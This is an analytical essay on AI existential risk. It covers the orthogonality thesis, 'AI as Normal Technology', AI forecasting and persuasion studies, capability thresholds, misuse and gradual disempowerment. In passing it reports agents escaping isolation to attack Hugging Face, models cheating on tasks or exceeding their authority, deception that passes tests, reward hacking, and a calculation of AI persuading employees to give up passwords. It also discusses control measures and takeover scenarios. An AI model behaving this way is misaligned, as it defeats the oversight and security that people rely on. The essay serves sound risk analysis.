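This describes well how chatbots handle most ordinary requests. It fits GPT-4o's refusal of the cancer plan that Thorstad proposed and the incomplete goal-directedness that Everitt and colleagues measured. But the orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist, so the behaviour of current chatbots cannot refute it. Heylighen's evidence is relevant to how likely a dangerous system is. If systems tend to pick up human values along with human knowledge, the danger is smaller than it would be if their goals were chosen at random.

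### From default behaviour to deliberate training

Heylighen describes what language models do "by default", but developers can change the default. For example, in the insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues, a small amount of further training changed the values GPT-4o expressed, although its original training on human texts was the same.

Heylighen predicts that the frame problem would return if a developer forced a system to judge everything by a single goal. A system trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and endless other things, and for the ways its solutions might interfere with one another. He thinks it "astronomically unlikely" that such a system could get into a position to exterminate humanity.

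This part of the argument fails because the filter does not have to contain human ethics. Chess programs cope with those 10⁸⁸ sequences by concentrating on promising positions, which they select by criteria unrelated to human welfare. A burglar notices an open window as quickly as an architect notices a crack in the wall. Heylighen shows that an intelligent system needs values in his broad sense, which includes any criterion of relevance. To show that the system would be safe, he would need it to have moral values, so his own argument uses "values" in two different senses.

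A dangerous system would not have to remove every possible obstacle either. Companies make paperclips without planning for every termite, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face found useful information and gained access to other computers without first listing everything that might go wrong.

He is more convincing when he says that training a system for a single goal would make it less flexible and creative, and so less useful. The forum post *orthogonality is expensive* makes the related argument that a fully general system, whose intelligence could serve any goal equally well, would be prohibitively expensive, so developers will usually build something more specialised. They are therefore unlikely to build a pure paperclip maximiser. But a company could take a model with broad human knowledge and train it to finish tasks or make money. The model could keep most of its flexibility while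 giving too little weight to the people its plans affected.

Heylighen also claims that the many values in a language model cannot be reduced to a single utility function, a formula that scores every outcome. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found some evidence against this. It used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations that led to a good or a bad outcome with different probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance of the good outcome from one and 20 per cent from the other. It tested whether models valued each starting situation according to where it was likely to lead, and they increasingly did. On open-ended questions, models that scored better on a test of general knowledge also more often chose the outcome they gave the highest utility.

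Models from 2025 or earlier stated these preferences in short answers, so the answers reveal little about how a model behaves during a long task. They do suggest that a model's preferences may become more consistent as it becomes more capable, although consistent preferences can be good.

### An argument without the ambiguity

Müller and Cannon defeat one version of the argument. Even if we define intelligence as skill at planning, and planning can serve any goal, it doesn't follow that a generally intelligent system is equally likely to have any goal. Such a system could also reflect on its goals, and we can't tell from the definition what goals it would have afterwards. But their objection does not defeat the standard argument, because a system that plans well enough across enough real-world tasks would be dangerous whatever else it could do. Widening the frame would let it think about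 morality without making it care about being moral. The Moral Realism Tall Order would defeat the argument if it were true, if the true morality protected people, and if the system learned it before doing any harm. Heylighen's objection narrows the argument from all possible minds to those that training produces.

A version that avoids the ambiguity can leave out the word "intelligence":

1. People may build systems that plan and act so well across many real-world tasks that people could not stop them if they resisted.
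2. Skill at planning does not guarantee that a system's final goals will protect people, and reflection may not correct bad goals before the system acts on them.
3. The methods people use to train these systems leave a serious chance that their final goals will give people too little weight.
4. A system with such goals would have reason to take or keep power at humanity's expense.

If all four are true, there is a serious chance of an existential catastrophe. The orthogonality thesis supports only the claim that planning skill does not guarantee good goals. Someone could accept everything Bostrom says about possible minds and still expect training to produce systems that care enough about people. Changing that person's mind would require evidence about training, such as the experiments in which models learned the wrong goal. The person could respond by pointing to how well current models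 understand human values and how often they act on them.

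## Does the danger depend on intelligence, or on capability and power?

If the standard argument doesn't need the word "intelligence", something else has to explain why an AI system would be dangerous. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that power matters, not intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Capability is the ability to perform tasks, and a very capable system can have very little power. An accountant may know how to move her company's money abroad, but she can't do it unless the bank accepts her signature.

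"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet. It predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades while people remain in control of it, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

### Where human power comes from

People who warn about superintelligence often draw a scale that runs from animals through humans to a machine far above both. Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence is not well defined across species and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. They also think the scale leaves out the source of human power. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

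Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI systems should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They accept chess as an exception, since a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. But they attribute this to the machine's speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole system.

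Critics reply that we don't need a precise scale to see that a person is more intelligent than a mouse. People have more power now than they did 50,000 years ago because of technology, but that doesn't explain why chimpanzees never built power stations. Our ancestors needed unusual mental abilities to invent tools and teach others to use them. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that mental ability alone does not bring power, but it greatly affects who can get it.

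The comparison with people who use AI has a different problem. If people can always use the latest system, every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people, and it becomes almost true by definition that AI cannot surpass them. A company director who approves everything her AI system recommends will perform as well as the system does, but she isn't controlling it. If the system is misaligned, she needs protection from it and is relying on it anyway. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related complaint. It questions whether "normal" is the right word for the future it takes Narayanan to be describing, in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI.

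### Two places to intervene

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They describe the fear of AI as a causal chain with two links:

greater capability → greater power → loss of control

People could prevent the loss of control either by stopping a capable AI system from gaining power or by ensuring that it does not use its power against people. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, those who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to align it. Narayanan and Kapoor would take the first approach.

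Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. An alignment researcher would try to build an agent whose goals don't lead it to steal. Someone who followed Narayanan and Kapoor would use controls that don't depend on knowing the agent's goals. They would give the agent access only to the accounts it needs, a principle that security engineers call "least privilege". A separate program would block unusually large payments, staff could reverse any payment within a day, and auditors would check the records. A simpler and more reliable AI system might also monitor the agent as it worked.

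They don't suggest that a person approve every action. That would remove most of the benefit of automation, and the person would probably start approving actions without checking them.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor add that controlling AI without aligning it does not seem particularly hard, and that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The attack on Hugging Face counts against both claims. OpenAI was still testing the agents involved, and they got around the isolation meant to contain them. Developers may learn to build better barriers, but in July 2026 even one of the leading companies could not easily break the first link.

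Limits on power also work only if people keep them, and people will want to remove them because an agent with access to more accounts can do more work. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this temptation, but they expect market forces to restrain it, since badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good for business. This is plausible when the mistakes soon cost the company money. But market forces would not restrain a company whose agent did excellent work until it had enough access to behave differently.

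### Would a dangerous system fail its early tests?

Narayanan and Kapoor treat Bostrom's paperclip maximiser as a system that takes its orders too literally. They imagine someone sending a robot to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible". If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a technology more important work only after it has done well at less important work, so they would never let a system without common sense make a decision that could threaten humanity.

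Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good reply to the story of the literal-minded genie, but it is less convincing about faults that people can live with. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol even though it had acknowledged cases of cheating in the model's system card, presumably because the model was useful anyway. On the other hand, GPT-6.1 Astra failed to stay within its authority, and OpenAI shelved it before public release, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

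The reply does not cover a system that behaves well, and so passes every early test, only because it is being tested or is still too weak to resist. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a system's internals, which the system cannot do to them, and that better AI also helps detect deception. Even if some deception went unnoticed, the system would still face defences such as financial controls and secure infrastructure.

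These advantages are real, but how much they help depends on how good the methods are. Developers can read some information from a model's internals, but the maps that Arghal and colleagues decoded were blurred and did not let the researchers control what the model did. Even if deception is an engineering problem, engineers may not solve it in time.

### What makes a risk "speculative"?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, a more precise term than "unlikely". They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already set, so the 2 per cent reflected how little the astronomers knew about it, and further measurements settled the question. In contrast, if an analyst gives nuclear war a 10 per cent chance in the next decade, most of the uncertainty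 is about what people will do, and measurements can't remove it.

They call a risk speculative if we don't know whether it is zero and further research could tell us. They count misalignment as speculative because the paperclip argument relies on assumptions about how AI systems work that may be false. They worry more about harms, such as greater inequality, that people cause by using AI for their own ends.

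Critics think the risk from AI is like the risk of nuclear war, because the outcome depends on many future choices by companies, governments and criminals. The risk from AI probably has a technical part as well as a part that depends on these choices. Researchers might find out whether a certain kind of training produces systems with dangerous goals, but they can't know whether a company under pressure will use that training anyway.

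Even a purely speculative risk can justify a lot of effort. Astronomers kept measuring the asteroid YR4 because a 2 per cent chance of impact in 2032 was too high to ignore. They also knew that more measurements would give them an answer years before then. Researchers can't count on this with misalignment, because the behaviour of today's systems may not show how more capable ones will behave.

### Can AI out-forecast trained people?

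Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. One is that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. They argue that chance causes much of the error in such forecasts, and that trained people are already close to the lowest error possible.

A short calculation shows what this limit means. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the sitting president has a 70 per cent chance of winning each of many elections. Someone who forecasts 70 per cent every time will score, on average,

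0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Nobody with the same information can do better, and a forecaster who always says 80 per cent does only slightly worse, at 0.22. But if better polls showed that the president had a 90 per cent chance in half of the elections and a 50 per cent chance in the rest, a forecaster who used them would score 0.17. The limit therefore depends on the available information, as Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide. An AI system could beat people by using the same information better or by finding more of it.

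Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models with a "scaffold", a program that leads the model through a long research process. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking one of these forecasters whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It started three helper agents and read 16 websites within two minutes, and after five minutes it put the chance at 7 per cent.

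The hardest human opponents for such systems are "superforecasters", the people with the best forecasting records. According to a 2015 study described in the Hindustan Times, they could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions, and in July 2026 it announced that AI had probably matched them. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) explains that this means their performance was statistically indistinguishable. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He has since changed his mind, though he now also works with an AI forecasting company.

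A draw is consistent with the prediction that AI would not win by a meaningful margin. We would expect a draw if people and AI were both close to the limit, but we would also see one for a while if AI were in the process of overtaking people.

In September 2026, an AI won a season of the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs finished second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. The Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

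This result comes closer to contradicting the prediction, because the winning AI beat every person who entered. But it falls short in several ways:

- The entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the cup was not a match against a trained team.
- Only some of the questions were political. One asked whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres, but others were about a hantavirus outbreak and the price of oil.
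- The cup covered about four months, so it says little about forecasts over several years.
- The order at the top could change quickly. About two weeks before the end, de Neufville's copy of the rankings had humans in second and third place.

Human forecasters also use AI for research, so some of those who lost may have used it. If so, the result is stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they compare AI with people who use it.

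Betting markets offer another kind of evidence, because their prices combine the judgements of people who have money at stake and can use any tool they like. The Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch had made 6 per cent since June on a $100,000 portfolio at the betting exchange Kalshi, and that a developer of a rival system had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. These profits are impressive, but we tend to hear about the traders who won. Some of the money may also have come from trading faster than others, or from bets that had nothing to do with geopolitics.

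### How much better could forecasts get?

*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, also from Astral Codex Ten, considers whether people are close to the limit. It discusses a 2010 study, co-authored by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports and 6 per cent on film revenues. Reeves thinks this suggests little predictable variation remained.

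The essay answers that a small percentage on this measure can represent a lot of knowledge. A sports model given both teams' records beat one told only which team was at home by 0.8 percentage points. The market did better by another 0.4 points, half the benefit of including the teams' records. Sports are also a poor test, because leagues try to match teams evenly so that nobody can predict the result. The essay gives a 70 per cent chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters, and says this should become clear within a year or two.

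Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has therefore held so far, but it is much closer to failing than it was in 2025. A proper test would have to compare the best AI systems with teams of superforecasters who have simple tools, on political questions only.

AI could also give its users power without forecasting more accurately than humans. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while an AI forecast from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An organisation that could afford one human forecast could instead use AI to examine hundreds of possible plans.

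### Can AI out-persuade trained people?

They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. Persuasion matters to the standard argument because a system that could talk people into giving it access would not have to break through technical barriers.

The largest test comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), which first appeared in June 2026. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers compared their results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

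The researchers gave the human persuaders good reason to try hard by offering the best performers in most groups prizes of up to £1,000. They also let the debaters choose the issues they expected to argue best.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
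| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 champion-level debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the average for AI.

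Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to human message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. People were largely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false.

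This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, because they thought machine speed would matter in few tasks outside games like chess. But it also suggests that the AI's advantage came from having more to say and being able to say it faster, rather than from superhuman insight into what moves people.

### Was it against their interest?

The policy conversations don't test the prediction directly, because people gave up nothing by changing an answer on a questionnaire, and the new answer may have been better.

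In the fourth experiment, the AI and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

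Donors lost up to a pound, but they may well have cared more about helping children than keeping the money. Narayanan and Kapoor raised this objection in 2025 about an earlier test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus. They noted that people often give to charity voluntarily, so such a test does not show that AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. They made this argument before this study appeared, so they are not just changing their standard in response to an unfavorable result.

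The study also leaves out the comparison they prefer. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that no human could use AI-written text. Canvassers with AI help could presumably have matched the AI by pasting in its messages, but then they would have contributed very little.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. When people received a new bonus about four and a half months after the charity conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. A system that needed lasting support would have to keep talking to people, but a temporary effect could be enough to get someone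 to hand over a password, which they can't take back by changing their mind.

Nobody has tested the prediction directly, partly because persuading people to harm themselves would be unethical. But the study shows that AI can beat highly trained people at a closely related task, which makes the prediction less likely to hold.

An AI might not need to be better than people in any single conversation. Suppose it has only a 1 per cent chance of persuading an employee to give up a password. If it contacts 300 employees and their decisions are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is

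1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A human fraudster with the same skill would have the same chance of succeeding after 300 conversations, but might need months to hold them. The AI could hold them all in an afternoon, before the first suspicious employee had time to warn the others.

### What have Narayanan and Kapoor said since?

They have kept their main claim, that many obstacles stand between what AI can do and its effects on society. In the 2026 Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan gives software engineering as an example. AI now writes most of the code, but companies still employ engineers to decide what to build and to take responsibility for the result. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, agrees that change will be slow but asks how far it will go, since new companies might organise themselves around AI from the start. How far it goes matters for existential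 risk because a slow transfer of power to AI could still be permanent.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan clarified that slow adoption does not protect people from misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They think safety from misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares. A misaligned system that escaped its developers would not have to wait for adoption either. The part of their case that relies on slow adoption therefore offers little reassurance about such a system, and safety would depend mostly on defences.

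They also admit in their guide that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. By November 2026 they were giving this possibility more attention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation whose first aims include measuring progress towards self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and want a broad set of defences, "of which alignment is only one part". They would put most of the extra effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

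So the two sides disagree less than the title of the original essay suggests. Someone who works on alignment can support limited access and better security, and Kapoor and colleagues can support alignment research. But if alignment failed, Kapoor and colleagues expect the other defences would hold, while people who fear superintelligence expect a sufficiently capable system would get through them.

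### Can capability thresholds replace a definition?

If danger depends on capability and power, developers may not need to define intelligence. Several leading AI companies have safety policies that set thresholds for particular capabilities, usually including cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI research. A model might cross a biological threshold if it could give someone with basic training enough help to make a dangerous pathogen. If tests suggest that a model has crossed the threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards, such as blocking certain requests and protecting the model from theft.

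A major advantage of focusing on capabilities is that people can test for them. Two researchers who disagree about whether a model is intelligent can still agree that it broke into a practice network. Test results also help people choose the right safeguards. A model that is good at hacking and bad at biology needs different safeguards from one with the opposite profile, and a single intelligence score wouldn't show that difference.

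A test can still measure the wrong thing. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, which shows very little about whether it could do a lawyer's job. They also describe a tool the company Epic made to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. A similar hidden flaw in a safety test could make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

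Long and open-ended work is especially hard to test. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was thousands of lines long, according to an article in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter. Google had not released the prompt or the code, so outsiders could not check how much human work went into the instructions or whether the agents had copied existing programs. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks that a program can check and its results on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. A threshold for AI research that used only checkable tasks could therefore give a false alarm.

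Thresholds also cover only the start of the chain from capability to loss of control. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call them "necessary but not always sufficient conditions for impact". The same hacking ability could shut down a hospital with old software and no backups, but barely affect one that had prepared. In *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, they summarise one essay as arguing that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. This is a reasonable warning against treating a single test result as a sudden turning point, but developers still have to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

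### Abilities that nobody has tested

A list of thresholds covers only the dangers someone has thought of. In a passage that Kapoor and Narayanan discuss, the journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because even its developers don't know which new abilities will emerge. Abilities can also come from combining systems. A test of one agent's hacking ability would not have measured what hundreds of agents could do by dividing the work, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

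A general concept of intelligence is useful here because it lets people reason about abilities before anyone can test them. Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems good at planning would seek resources and protect themselves, although no system at the time could do much of either. Similarly, if a model learns unfamiliar skills quickly, Chollet's definition gives a reason to expect that it could learn dangerous skills that nobody has listed.

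Such reasoning is much less reliable than a test, because AI systems can have very uneven abilities, as the tiny model trained only on ARC puzzles does. A general measure of intelligence can therefore give us a reason to look for a danger, but it can't show that the danger exists.

Limits on power offer some protection against unknown abilities. A developer can restrict how many computers an agent controls, how much money it can spend and how long it can run before someone reviews its work. The developer can easily state and measure these limits without guessing what the agent might try. But the limits work only if the agent can't get around them, so the developer still needs to know something about its abilities.

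Suppose a new model is much better than its predecessor at unfamiliar games and long projects, but stays just below the thresholds for hacking and biology. A developer who looked only at the thresholds could release it with the same safeguards and access as the old one, while one who also considered the general improvement would first look for dangerous abilities that the tests had missed.

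## Is misalignment the main way AI could cause an existential catastrophe?

An AI system that did exactly what its operator wanted could still help him start a pandemic or overthrow a government. People who call misalignment the main danger from AI therefore need to say what they mean by "main". They could mean that:

- misalignment is the most probable way for AI to cause an existential catastrophe;
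- it is the danger most specific to AI, because other technologies don't create it; or
- people have to solve it before they can deal with the other dangers.

One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, bee stings are a danger specific to beekeeping, but a beekeeper is far more likely to die of heart disease.

The best argument that misalignment is the most likely way for AI to cause an existential catastrophe is that it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Few people want to kill or enslave everyone, but many companies want to build very capable systems. Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking showed that a system can pick up harmful behaviour that nobody trained it for. Unlike a virus or a flood, a misaligned system could also have a lasting reason to stop people from recovering.

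The claim that misalignment is specific to AI is easier to defend. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. Two of them, falling behind a rival and going to war, are familiar from earlier arms races. The new danger is that people could lose control of their future to the AI systems themselves. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) contrasts such systems with nuclear contamination, which is hard to contain but isn't trying to spread.

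In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe a common view among people who expect superintelligence, which holds that misalignment has to come first. On this view, people will permanently lose power if they fail to align AI, but if they succeed, they can use the aligned AI to solve all their other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this view, for reasons that depend on what the other dangers are.

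### Deliberate misuse

AI can make misuse more dangerous by removing the need for expertise and helpers. Grey and Segerie suggest that one motivated person with AI might do what once took a team of experts and a lot of money, such as designing a new pathogen or attacking a power grid. Most such attacks would leave enough survivors to rebuild, so they would not be existential.

Whether alignment would reduce misuse depends on whose intentions the system follows. A system that follows only its user's intentions will help a terrorist more reliably than a badly aligned one would. A system that follows its developer's rules may refuse, unless he can trick it or steal a copy and retrain it. Solving alignment in the narrow sense therefore doesn't remove misuse and could make it worse, while aligning systems with humanity's interests would reduce it.

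Misuse and misalignment can also combine. Grey and Segerie point out that someone could misuse AI by corrupting a system's training, leaving it misaligned. They cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which do not fit a single category. Any estimate of which route is most likely will depend partly on how these mixed cases are classified.

### A small group with obedient AI

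A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and they can refuse his orders or turn against him. AI systems that did their work and always obeyed would remove this constraint. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that people who controlled an AI system powerful enough to dominate humanity could take over secretly, or manipulate a population into accepting them as leaders. They doubt that anyone could be trusted with so much power. Giving several people access to such systems might not help, because any one person could try to subjugate the rest.

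A dictatorship run or enforced by AI could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because it might never end. Software doesn't have to grow old as human dictators do, or desert the regime as their supporters can.

Better alignment makes this route more dangerous. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain, nobody can use an AI system to run a dictatorship unless it reliably does what they want. They call the result a trade-off between misalignment and misuse, and a simple model shows how it works. Let *a* be the chance that the first system capable of taking over is aligned with its operators. If it is misaligned, it causes a catastrophe with probability *t*. If it is aligned, its operators use it to cause one with probability *m*. Then

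total risk = (1 − a) × t + a × m

Suppose that *t* is 50 per cent and *m* is 10 per cent.

| Chance that the system is aligned | Risk from misalignment | Risk from its operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 90% | 5% | 9% | 14% |

In this example, progress on alignment cuts the total risk by more than half, but it nearly doubles the risk from the operators, who become the more probable source of catastrophe. So misalignment could stop being the most probable route because people had worked hard on it, just as a disease can stop being a country's main cause of death after a vaccination campaign.

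Alignment lowers the total risk whenever *t* is greater than *m*. Someone who thinks that almost any operator would abuse such power, and that a misaligned system might well leave people alone, should expect alignment to raise the risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't quantify either danger, but they regard both as severe.

They also think many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of misuse. Other techniques could in principle avoid this, for example by giving a system the lasting goal of protecting people from harm, whatever its operator says. To reduce misuse, they recommend making systems robust, limiting what those systems can do, whatever their goals, and above all governing them well. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the production of advanced chips across democratic countries, so that no single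 group controls the most capable systems.

### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to run. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and for over a century about 60 per cent of output has gone to workers' pay. Companies need workers, workers spend their wages, and companies decide what to produce based on that spending.

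If AI does most of the work, wages no longer connect companies to people in this way. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, so competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes replacement more likely.

A similar change could affect governments. Most rely on taxes from their citizens' work, so they gain from a healthy and educated population. They also depend on police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for its security would depend much less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue and can more easily ignore their people. But that outcome isn't fixed, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

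Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be comfortable, perhaps living on payments from the state, but have little influence over what the economy produces or how the state governs them. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of human influence could become permanent and might lead to extinction.

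Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed what was happening and turned to the government for protection, companies would use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion. Fixing one weakness can also create another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people no longer depend on employers, but they depend on a state that has less need of them.

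Solving AI alignment would not remove this danger. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the drift can happen while each system successfully follows its instructions, as when a haulage company's AI cuts costs, a ministry's AI processes claims quickly, and a party's AI wins votes. They use "alignment" for societies as well as machines, so in their terms this is a failure to align the economy and the state. But engineers can't fix it by giving each AI system the right goal. Trustworthy AI might even speed up the change, since people would be more willing to rely on it.

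A critic could ask why the owners of aligned systems would lose power too. If a company's AI really serves its owners, they can ask whether handing over more decisions is in their long-term interest. A small group of owners might then rule, which would be terrible for everyone else but would not disempower all of humanity. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI may work too fast and at too large a scale for owners to supervise, and that careful owners will lose business to careless ones. This is plausible in a competitive market, but less so where a few large companies or governments could agree to slow down.

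*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This assumption needs its own argument, because mass unemployment could lead to strikes, new laws or a collapse in sales, any of which might slow the companies that build AI.

### Many small harms

Ord treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, the moment when humanity fails. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this kind of risk "decisive" and distinguishes it from an "accumulative" kind, in which smaller harms that people usually treat as ethical or social problems build up until they pass a critical threshold.

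*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the mechanism as a gradual loss of resilience. For example, fake videos might weaken trust in public information, cyberattacks might damage hospitals and banks, and unemployment might strain government budgets. Society could then collapse in a pandemic that it would once have survived.

Better alignment would prevent some of these harms, such as those from systems that deceive their users, but it would do little about fake videos people make on purpose or jobs that disappear because AI does them well. For these other harms, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs.

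Accumulated harms could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but it is less plausible that the catastrophe would be existential. Societies have collapsed before, and people have rebuilt. Grey and Segerie cite an argument that an unrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. The danger is greater if the damage also leads to a lasting loss of control like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

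### Could a well-aligned superintelligence endanger us?

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that even a well-aligned superintelligence might threaten our survival, because the danger lies in general intelligence itself. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years without general intelligence. Our species is about 300,000 years old and can already destroy itself with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. According to Klotz, no other species has created comparable threats to its own existence.

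He doesn't think this is an accident. Anyone who understands the world well enough to transform it can also damage it in ways they fail to predict. The knowledge that lets people cure a genetic disease may also let them make a more dangerous pathogen. An aligned superintelligence would have the same ability, and might reach dangerous inventions much faster than people would.

Klotz also looks for evidence that intelligence helps species survive disasters, and finds none. After an asteroid struck Earth 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals that ate a varied diet and could shelter underground or in water. He cites a 2016 study that found that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

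The biological evidence tells us little about AI. Litter size has no equivalent in software, and we have only one generally intelligent species to study. Horseshoe crabs are a biased example because we chose them for having survived. Klotz acknowledges this bias and accepts that an intelligent species might deflect an asteroid that would wipe out any other species. He replies that people have so far created existential risks faster than they have learned to prevent them.

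Klotz's definition of intelligence causes a further difficulty. He treats intelligence as a judgement about how well a system handles particular situations, not as a property it carries from one situation to the next, and argues that we therefore cannot call it valuable in the abstract. By the same reasoning, we cannot call it dangerous in the abstract either. People who could ask an aligned superintelligence about an invention's risks before building it would be in a very different situation from people who had to find out by trying.

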